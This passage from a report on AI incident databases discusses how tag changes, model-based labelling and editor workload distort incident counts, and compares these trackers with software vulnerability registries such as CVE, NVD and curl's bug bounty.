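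New entries should have tags for both the specific system and its general class whenever the evidence supports them. But an editor who corrects an old entry for another reason doesn't have to research its missing system tags. Suppose 40 incidents involved AI agents in 2025 and another 40 in 2027, and editors tag all of the later ones but only a quarter of the earlier ones. A search for the AI agent tag would show 10 incidents in 2025 and 40 in 2027.

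Researching hundreds of old entries would delay new ones, so it is sensible for editors to reopen an old entry only when they have a reason to. But famous incidents attract new reports and lawsuits that give editors a reason, so their tags are probably more up to date than those of obscure incidents.

Some tags have a narrower meaning than a researcher might expect. "Deepfake technology" covers only media that deceptively depicts a real person, not all synthetic media. If editors correct older entries tagged too loosely, the number of incidents tagged as deepfakes will fall.

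Merging two tags also changes counts. Suppose a company appears under its legal name in 30 incidents and under a shorter name in 12, including 5 that use both names. After an editor merges the tags, the company has 37 incidents, and a ranking of companies could suddenly change as a result. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date they accessed the data.

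A tag can also stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. ChatGPT used very different models in 2022 and 2026, so a trend in "ChatGPT incidents" across those years covers more than one system.

AIID may still make a larger change. In their study of the database, Paeth and colleagues said they planned to harmonise its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". Version 2 of the guide still uses AIID's term and definition. If AIID fully adopted the OECD's definitions, near misses would no longer count as incidents. Incident 8, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, would become a hazard, and AIID's incident count would drop solely because the definitions had changed.

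### CSET's discontinued labels

When the AI Incident Database (AIID) launched its first taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database would support several perspectives because reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. AIID's *List of taxonomies* now includes three that people or software have applied: CSET's harm labels, the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy.

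A new taxonomy can sit beside an old one instead of overwriting it, which limits the damage from drift. But people can stop applying a taxonomy to new incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted CSET labels on 214 of more than 750 incidents. CSET says it labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since discontinued the work. CSET's higher figure may include labels that were not yet public or came from an earlier edition of the taxonomy.

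Even if CSET had labeled 300 incidents, that would be about a fifth of the 1,460 in AIID in spring 2026, and the share has fallen since. CSET's labels can't be used to track trends in harm after mid-2024, when most of the incidents involving AI agents occurred.

CSET's labels could still be useful for testing other labellers, such as the language model that labels incidents for the MIT tracker. The tracker's severity scale and types of harm build on CSET's, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, so researchers could compare the two sets of labels for the same incidents. The MIT scale adds numerical criteria, though, so some disagreements would come from the definitions rather than the labeller.

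### Agreement between people and models

If a new labeller agrees closely with the old one, replacing one with the other should cause little drift. Studies of AI incidents have mostly compared models with people, and their designs differ so much that the results aren't directly comparable:

| Study and label | Who was compared | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues, vehicle injuries | Three people with each other | Selected incidents | kappa 0.56 |
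| Same | Claude 3.5 Haiku with each person | Same | kappa 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots and self-harm | Four people with each other | Selected incidents | kappa 0.68 |
| Same | Claude 3.5 Haiku with each person | Same | kappa 0.81 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all labels | Claude Opus 5.5 with one person | 100 incidents | kappa 0.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues, benchmark labels | Two experts who reviewed a model's suggestions | 2,285 incidents | kappa 0.74 |
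| Zhang and colleagues, risk level | Two trained models with the experts' final labels | About 460 incidents | 51% and 54% accuracy |

The scores from Mengesha and colleagues' study combine two decisions: whether the incident involved the right subject and whether the harmful event in question had occurred. Combining them hides a weakness in the second. For vehicles, kappa on the second decision was only 0.51 between the model and a person, compared with 0.80 between two people.

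One reason may be that labellers could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and the model was instructed to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. An incident needs two "true" answers to count as a full match, so if the model answers "indeterminate" and a person answers "false", they disagree about the event but agree that the incident is not a full match.

Their kappa is also hard to apply to a whole database because they drew incidents separately from the model's full matches, partial matches and rejections, which made matches much more common in the sample than in AIID. Suppose a model gives the same answer as a person 90% of the time, whether or not the person sees a match. Kappa would be 0.80 if the person saw a match in half of the incidents, but 0.43 if the person saw a match in only 5% of them.

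The figure of 0.92 in Allmendinger and colleagues' study is high, but it combines several labels and involves only one person, so it can't show how often a second person would have agreed. They also compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three runs on a tenth of the incidents. Kappa was stable for the type of risk, at 0.88 to 0.90, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system, although the definition and the models stayed the same. Curators who see a shift of this size after upgrading their tracker's model should check whether a second run with the same model produces a similar shift before they attribute it to the upgrade.

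RiskNet's kappa of 0.74 may be too high, because both experts started from the same model's suggestions. If each expert independently accepted the suggestion without much thought in half of the cases, they would automatically agree on a quarter of all cases.

RiskNet's risk levels are much less reliable. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the experts on only 54% of the test incidents, so nearly half of the risk levels could be wrong. The levels come from the EU's AI Act, which mostly sorts AI systems by purpose, not incidents by harm. A system for screening job applicants can be "high risk" even if a particular mistake it makes is trivial. This mismatch may also explain why the same label was difficult for both people and models in the MIT study.

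High accuracy can also mislead. The same model was correct 94% of the time about whether an incident happened before or after the system's release, but its F1 score for this label, apparently averaged over the possible answers, was only 0.34. A model could get similar scores by giving nearly every incident the most common answer, and it would then miss almost any rise in harm during development or testing.

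### Agreement on a category that doesn't fit the question

AIM has a label for incidents that affect workers. Ledford found that the label covers both people whose jobs AI changes or replaces and engineers under pressure at AI companies. Even if every labeller applied it identically, an analyst could not count these records to learn how often AI harms people in ordinary workplaces.

The number of categories also affects the results. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had told investors about the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. With 24 types of risk, companies had never disclosed the relevant type in 50% of cases. For the same incidents and company filings, the figure fell to 42% with seven broader types, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted. Readers can't use a high kappa to determine which of these percentages is the most meaningful.

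As a separate check on the categories, the study therefore had two independent coders review a sample of 94 incidents that the method had counted as disclosed both before and after the event. In 89 of them, the company's warning described the kind of harm that occurred. But almost half of these valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, so investors may have learned very little even from a correctly matched warning.

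### Labour harms that are hard to find

Incidents already in a tracker can be hard to find if the tracker has no category for them. Ledford wanted to know how AI affects American workers, but AIID offered no direct way to filter for workers. AIM had a label for workers, which returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, but those results had the problems described above.

The closest CSET labels describe things like the task an AI system performed. If an organisation replaces the staff of an eating disorder helpline with a chatbot, the task label is "chatbot". Someone studying job losses would not find the case by that label, and the label doesn't cover the emotional work the staff used to do.

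Ledford's keyword search found 57 labour incidents among AIID's 721, but it probably missed many others. Fewer than a third of the 533 reports on those 57 incidents contained any of the seven search terms. If each report about a labour incident had a 30% chance of containing a search term, independently of the others, the search would find 97% of incidents with ten reports but only 30% of those with a single report.

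The 57 incidents fit this pattern, averaging about nine reports each, compared with about five for the whole database. Well-known disputes, such as those over Amazon's hiring software, were easy to find, but a warehouse accident covered by one local newspaper could easily be missed.

Ledford also had to decide what counted as labour. The study included the unauthorised use of a performer's likeness but excluded errors in unemployment benefits. Another researcher could reasonably make different choices and get a different total.

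Version 2 of AIID's guide doesn't solve this problem. Its list of preferred terms includes "road users" and "AI coding assistant users" but not "workers", although editors can create other tags. If editors added a "workers" tag and used it only for new incidents, a chart would make it look as if AI had just begun to harm workers. They would also need to search older incidents for harm to workers, and a language model could suggest candidates from the full reports. Mylius says that being able to apply new categories to old data is one of the main reasons to automate labelling.

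### Keeping older and newer records comparable

Trackers can't avoid drift completely, because categories that never changed would become useless as AI changed. They can make it visible, and some of the tools already exist:

- **Versioned definitions.** AIID's guide has a version number and date, which Atherton and McGregor ask people to cite. It would help even more if every record listed the version that its editor had followed.
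- **Dated snapshots.** AIID publishes copies of its data. Mengesha and colleagues used one with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, so another team can repeat the analysis on the same records. AIM has no bulk download, so its earlier contents are hard to recover unless someone saved them.
- **Stored model names and prompts.** The tool that Mengesha and colleagues built logs the exact model for each run, and Allmendinger and colleagues released their labelling instructions. The OECD names GPT-4o but not which of its several versions AIM uses, and its methodology page does not include the prompts.
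- **A fixed reference set.** A tracker can keep several hundred events with known labels and classify them again whenever it changes its model or definition.

The reference set is the most useful of these because it measures the size of a change. Suppose a set contains 500 records, and a new model adds the label "psychological harm" to 40 and removes it from 20. The net increase is 20 records, or 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 7 points. The tracker could publish this figure beside its chart so readers don't mistake a 4-point jump for a real trend.

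The set should include events that the tracker rejected, since a new model may also admit different events. The tracker should keep part of the set private, because AI companies could otherwise train a model on the answers. The set also needs new cases every year, since one from 2022 contains few cases involving AI agents and can't show how a model handles them. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating growth in a category such as "Other" as another warning sign, because it may mean that new kinds of harm are appearing and not just that the labeller made mistakes.

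### Comparing drift in software and editors

No tracker appears to have tested whether software or human editors drift more. Software probably changes suddenly, when a company retires a model or someone rewrites a prompt, while editors probably change more gradually, as people join or leave and public attitudes to a harm shift. A model that the tracker controls, such as RiskNet's, can keep applying the same rules for years, but it may handle new kinds of incident badly.

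A fair test would start with about 500 events from several years and the source documents available at the time. Each year, the tracker's current software and a group of current editors would label all the events twice, once using the original definitions and once using the latest ones, without seeing any earlier labels. Year-to-year changes under the original definitions would show drift in the labellers, and differences between the two sets of labels from the same year would show the effect of the new definitions.

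Both groups should also repeat part of the work within a few weeks, because some labels will change by chance. Some of the editors would need to be new to the events, since an editor who remembers last year's label will seem more consistent than they are.

The main result should be the net change in each category, not the total number of changed labels. Editors who move 30 records into a category and 30 out are inconsistent but leave the trend line unchanged, while software that moves only 20 records, all in the same direction, is more consistent but distorts the trend more. The test would have to run for at least three or four years to include several changes of model and staff.

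## Workload, burnout and lessons from vulnerability registries

Audits, reference sets and careful grouping all take time, and the trackers that rely on human editors have very few people to do this work. AIID publishes its contributors' names, so outsiders can see how much of the work falls on one person.

### One editor and 122 other named contributors

In May 2024, Daniel Atherton, now AIID's lead editor, had submitted 149 of its 657 incidents, or 23%. Agarwal and Nene found that the top seven names accounted for more than 70%. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, and another was AIAAIC, a separate tracker. The AI Incident Database's *About* page shows how the top three names had changed by summer 2026:

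| Submitter | Incidents, May 2024 | Incidents, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 149 | 902 |
| Anonymous | 96 | 156 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 93 |

Over the same period, the database grew by roughly 800 to 950 incidents, depending on when the newer count was taken. Atherton's total grew by 753, so he submitted about four out of five of the new incidents, and possibly more.

AIID has attracted more contributors, but not enough to spread the work. Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters in 2024, when the database held about 3,300 reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 by spring 2026. Atherton is credited with 3,336 of the 4,932 submissions from those 123 people, and the other 122 averaged about 13 each.

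One experienced editor probably applies the rules more consistently than 20 occasional ones, and without Atherton the database would be far smaller. But AIID's counts also depend on his schedule. If he had taken May through July 2026 off and nobody had replaced him, the database might have added only about 30 incidents instead of 148, which on a chart would have looked like an 80% fall in AI incidents.

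### Two listed editors and a tight budget

*Editor’s Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduces four AIID editors, two staff and two volunteers, who each described the hardest part of the job. Atherton found it difficult to establish the order of events and exactly who had been harmed, since an article may describe one victim and merely mention others. Kate Perkins spent a lot of time looking for the first date of harm and the system's developer. Janet Schwartz often had to find related articles because a report covered only part of a larger story. Lam mainly struggled to decide whether something was an incident at all.

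Three years later, the AI Incident Database listed two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor. Atherton also teaches English at Georgetown University, and McGregor is also the executive director of the organisation behind the database. In the acknowledgements for his May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) credited Atherton as the only member of the editing team.

New editors may be hard to find. In 2023, half of the active editors had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents. If one person now submits most of the incidents, few others are getting that practice.

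AIID had a backlog of reports in 2022 that led McGregor and colleagues to create the issue category, but they didn't say how many reports were waiting. According to AIID's website, groups at Georgetown and the University of California, Irvine, have also collected large numbers of incidents that are not yet in the database.

Other curated work has stopped altogether, including CSET's labelling of AIID's incidents, which ended in 2024. The old labels are still online, so visitors may not notice that nobody is adding new ones.

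Money is also short. In 2024, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described AI incident databases as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations. In January 2026, McGregor wrote in *Funding the AIID* that AIID had always had a tight budget and that its costs were rising. In November, visitors had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and in December the traffic exceeded what AIID's servers could handle for free. McGregor suspected that some of the visitors were AI agents. If so, automation is raising the costs of a tracker that people still edit.

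McGregor doesn't think philanthropy is well suited to funding maintenance, and hopes that companies selling risk and compliance services will become long-term sponsors. In return, they would get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship could pay for another editor, but it would create a conflict of interest because compliance companies sell more when AI looks dangerous. AIID would need to keep sponsors out of decisions about which incidents to accept.

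### Evidence of burnout

None of AIID's editors appears to have publicly reported burnout. They have a heavy workload, the list of editors is shrinking, and the project is short of money. Any of these could cause burnout, but people also leave projects for new jobs or because a contract ends.

AIID's newsletters have also become less frequent, which is an ambiguous sign of overwork. According to the dates on the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, its roundups of new incidents were monthly in the first half of 2024, covered two months at a time from that August, and have covered three months at a time since August 2025. A heavy workload could explain the change, but Atherton may have preferred longer newsletters, and he also co-wrote a much longer editorial guide during this period.

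AIID could learn more by publishing the length of its queue and how long submissions wait. A growing queue would show that the editors can't keep up, whether or not their health suffers. These figures would also help analysts tell a real fall in incidents from a slow month of editing.

### The hours needed to review an automated feed

Suppose a person had to approve every record that software selected for a tracker. The OECD's higher figure for AIM is about 30 new records a day. If each took 20 minutes, the work would take 10 hours a day, or 3,650 hours a year.

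The 20 minutes is an assumption, since AIID doesn't publish how long its editors take. It has to cover all the steps that Atherton and McGregor require, from searching for an existing record to writing a description of about 500 characters. A lawsuit over one faulty legal brief might take 10 minutes, while a disinformation campaign reported in three languages could take all afternoon.

Screening every candidate would take much longer. At two minutes each, AIM's 1,000 daily events would require about 12,200 hours a year. Reviewers would still have to write records for the events they accepted. The last column is based on an assumed 1,800 working hours a year per full-time employee.

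| Task | Items a day | Minutes each | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review selected records | 30 | 20 | 3,650 | 2.0 |
| Review selected records more slowly | 30 | 60 | 10,950 | 6.1 |
| Screen all candidates | 1,000 | 2 | 12,200 | 6.8 |
| Screen all candidates, then write 30 records | 1,000 and 30 | 2 and 20 | 15,800 | 8.8 |

Rejecting a bad record is quicker than completing a good one. If half of the 30 records were false positives that took five minutes each to reject, the first task would take about 2,300 hours instead of 3,650. But a second independent reviewer would double the hours, and the table leaves out time for training, corrections and updates to old records.

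An intergovernmental organisation like the OECD could afford two full-time reviewers. For AIID, they would be a large expansion, because 30 records a day is about 19 times its pace from May through July 2026. The greatest uncertainty is the time per record. If each review took an hour, reviewing only the selected records would take almost as long as screening every candidate for two minutes each.

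### How a software vulnerability gets its record

Public vulnerability registries have existed in software security for over 25 years and have far more money and staff than AI incident trackers. They also divide the work differently. Many organisations create the basic records, and a central team adds the details.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives software flaws shared identifiers. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in 2017. Hundreds of organisations, including many software companies, can assign identifiers, usually for flaws in their own products. They write a short record of each flaw and publish it on a shared list. The non-profit MITRE maintains the program for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

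The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies each new record automatically within about an hour. Its analysts then add:

- a score for the severity of the flaw
- the type of weakness that caused it
- the affected products and versions, in a format that software can read
- links to relevant public sources

This step, called enrichment, lets a hospital's security software check automatically whether the hospital runs an affected version, and helps staff decide what to fix first. The first and third items took up about 80% of analysts' time, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

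NVD analysts work from public information, much as AIID's editors do, and don't normally reproduce vulnerabilities themselves. Their workload is therefore a useful comparison for incident editing.

### NVD's backlog

NVD mostly kept up with new records until February 2024, when the contract for its analysts lapsed. The original contractor had become ineligible because a larger company had bought it. NIST had known about the problem since July 2022 but did not have a new contract in place until May 2024, and the new analysts weren't fully trained until November. CISA had also stopped contributing nearly $3.8 million a year, about half of NVD's funding.

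About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June 2024. NIST promised to clear them by the end of September, which would have required its analysts to process about 6,200 records a month. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team working solely on enrichment could have processed only about 5,300. Actual output never exceeded 5,000 a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog had grown to more than 27,000.

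Better management could have avoided part of this, but the number of new records was also rising quickly. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind. The inspectors expected more than 60,000 new records in 2026. In April, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

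That month, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability. It still lists them all but now prioritises certain groups, including flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in critical software, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority", though users can request enrichment by email. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation had already provided one.

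NIST moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This doesn't enrich any records, but it is more honest than setting another deadline that the analysts can't meet. A company that uses an obscure product now knows not to wait for NVD to enrich the relevant records.

The CVE Program nearly lost its funding in 2025. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, but security teams around the world had discovered that their shared system for naming vulnerabilities depended on a single government contract.

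### Costs, duplicated work and disagreement about severity

NVD's budget gives a rough idea of what human-reviewed records cost. CISA's $3.8 million was about half of the budget for the 2023 fiscal year, so the total was about $7.6 million. Before 2025, NVD's analysts had never enriched more than about 29,000 records in a year, so each record cost roughly $260 or more. That figure also covers the website, the list of product names and everything else NVD does. At the same rate, 30 AI incident records a day would cost nearly $3 million a year.

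In May 2024, CISA started its own programme to enrich vulnerability records, which largely overlapped with the work of NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The two agencies didn't coordinate, although they used the same contractor. By the end of 2025, they had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, which cost NIST about $200,000 in analysts' time, or no more than about $10 each. AI trackers probably duplicate a lot of work too, because AIID, AIAAIC and AIM often cover the same events and each labels them separately.

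More staff would not necessarily make the labels reliable. To test NVD's severity scoring, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had its own cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two specialists working on each. The two chose identical sets of ratings for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities (12%). An AI model was similarly inconsistent. NIST replied that its own analysts receive months of training and that it double-checks every score.

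The 12% figure makes specialists look less consistent than they are, because the scoring system has eight separate questions and a difference on any one counts as a mismatch. If two specialists agreed on each question 77% of the time, independently of the other questions, they would agree on all eight in 12% of cases (0.77^8). Still, if specialists often disagree about the severity of a software flaw even with a detailed public specification, it is unsurprising that the two experts in the MIT study agreed only weakly about the severity of AI incidents, which can involve suicide or discrimination.

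### Machine-written reports and curl's bug bounty

NVD's analysts receive records that another organisation has already accepted. Software maintainers have to deal with the raw reports, and language models have made this much harder.

The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. Language models then made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had identified one.

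Each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. Most of the team are volunteers who can give only a few hours a week. If each report takes three people one hour, the team spends 20 person-hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 60 when 5% are.

Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 and wrote that the bad reports took a serious mental toll. His account is much better evidence of strain than anything available about AIID's editors, though it comes from a different kind of work.

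Yet AI tools also helped curl. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible bugs he had found with AI-assisted tools, which led to dozens of fixes. The list was useful because a skilled person had selected the tools and checked the results before sending them. By spring 2026, Stenberg said that bad reports had become less common, but good ones were arriving so quickly that he spent hours a day on them.

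This suggests that more accurate software may not reduce the workload of editors at AI incident trackers. If software finds twice as many real incidents, editors have twice as many records to complete. The curl case is also relevant to the OECD's plan to let outsiders submit incidents to AIM. A language model can write a plausible account of an AI failure in seconds, but a reviewer might need an hour to find out that the company it names doesn't exist.

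AIID is less exposed to large numbers of false submissions because it doesn't pay for submissions and asks for a published source. But a contributor might still submit false reports to get attention or a higher place on the public leaderboard, and a company could try to harm a rival by submitting many allegations against it.

### Lessons for AI incident trackers

Separating the basic record from its enrichment would work well for AI incidents. A tracker could publish a short description and a link as soon as an editor accepted an event, then add severity, cause and other labels later. Visitors could then look up a robotaxi crash before anyone had classified it. The tracker should show which labels are missing, as NIST now does with its status labels, so nobody mistakes an unlabelled incident for a harmless one.

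Priorities also need deadlines. NIST said it had always put actively exploited flaws first, but it hadn't defined how quickly analysts should process them. The inspectors considered one weekday reasonable, and 34% of the flaws they tested had taken longer. An AI tracker might promise to review any report of an alleged death within two days and publish how often it met that deadline.

Prioritising severe cases skews statistics based on the labelled incidents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and editors label all of those but only a tenth of the rest. Severe cases then make up 53% of the 190 labelled incidents, although their true share is 10%. To correct this, editors would need to label a random sample of the lower-priority incidents and give those more weight in any chart.

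AIID's founders hoped to copy CVE's network of organisations that assign identifiers. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed starting each incident number with the issuing organisation's name, so that a national database could add its own records without confusion. "AIID" was the only such name at the time. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (June 2026) acknowledged that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data had not developed.

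McGregor blames legal liability for much of this. A software company has good reason to publish a flaw once it has a fix, because its customers need to install the fix. An AI company that writes a detailed account of how its chatbot harmed a teenager may have to hand that document to the family's lawyers. The company therefore has an incentive to keep poor records of the events that outsiders most need to understand. Many companies do record user complaints and software bugs, which can serve a similar purpose without describing anyone as harmed.

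He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as an attacker stealing data through a chatbot, because institutions for sharing security data already exist. This would probably be easier than passing a general reporting law, but it wouldn't cover a discriminatory hiring tool or a wrongful arrest.

AI incident reports are also often harder to verify than vulnerability reports. A report about a flaw in curl can give the version and the exact steps, which a maintainer can follow to see whether the program fails. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can test whether the death would have happened without it. AIID can ask for a court filing or an article, but the document may prove only that somebody made the allegation. More staff can reduce a backlog of such cases, but they can't confirm them all.

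Vulnerability registries and incident trackers also count different things. A flaw gets one CVE number however often attackers exploit it, and there may be little left to record after it is fixed. An AI incident tracker tries to record each harmful event, so its workload grows with both the number of people using AI and the number of faulty systems. AIID limits this growth by attaching similar events to one incident as variants, but its editors then have less information about each victim.

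### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lies between a software registry and an incident tracker. Like CVE, it catalogues weaknesses, which can be listed even if they have harmed no one, but it covers ethics and performance as well as security. According to Agarwal and Nene, it is also meant to record how people tested for each kind of harm and how developers might reduce it.

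AVID has one kind of entry for general weaknesses and another for particular examples of them, such as a test of one model. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model recommends lower salaries for applicants with women's names. The general entry would describe the bias, and a specific entry would identify the model and explain the test. Another researcher could then send the model hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare its answers.

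This is much easier to check than a woman's claim that she lost a job because of an employer's AI system. The test doesn't require the employer's records or knowledge of what would have happened without AI. But it can't show that any employer used the model this way, so a proven weakness recorded in AVID is not evidence of an incident.

Reproducing an AI failure is even harder than reproducing a flaw in curl, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). It takes about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. Software can easily run these attempts, but someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, and people may disagree about that just as they do about severity.

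Whether misuse counts as a security incident also depends on what the model's developer intended. McGregor suggests treating it as one when a company's hosted model responds to a request it was supposed to refuse, which a reviewer can test by repeating the request. If the developer never meant to block the request, the response may be just as harmful, but there is no failed safeguard to reproduce.

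Even a good test of a hosted model can become impossible to repeat, because companies update these models and eventually retire them, whereas old versions of curl remain available. AVID's reviewers can avoid part of this problem by recording the prompts, outputs, settings and exact model version while the model is still running. Once it is gone, they can check the researcher's records but can't rerun the test, much like an AIID editor working from a newspaper article.
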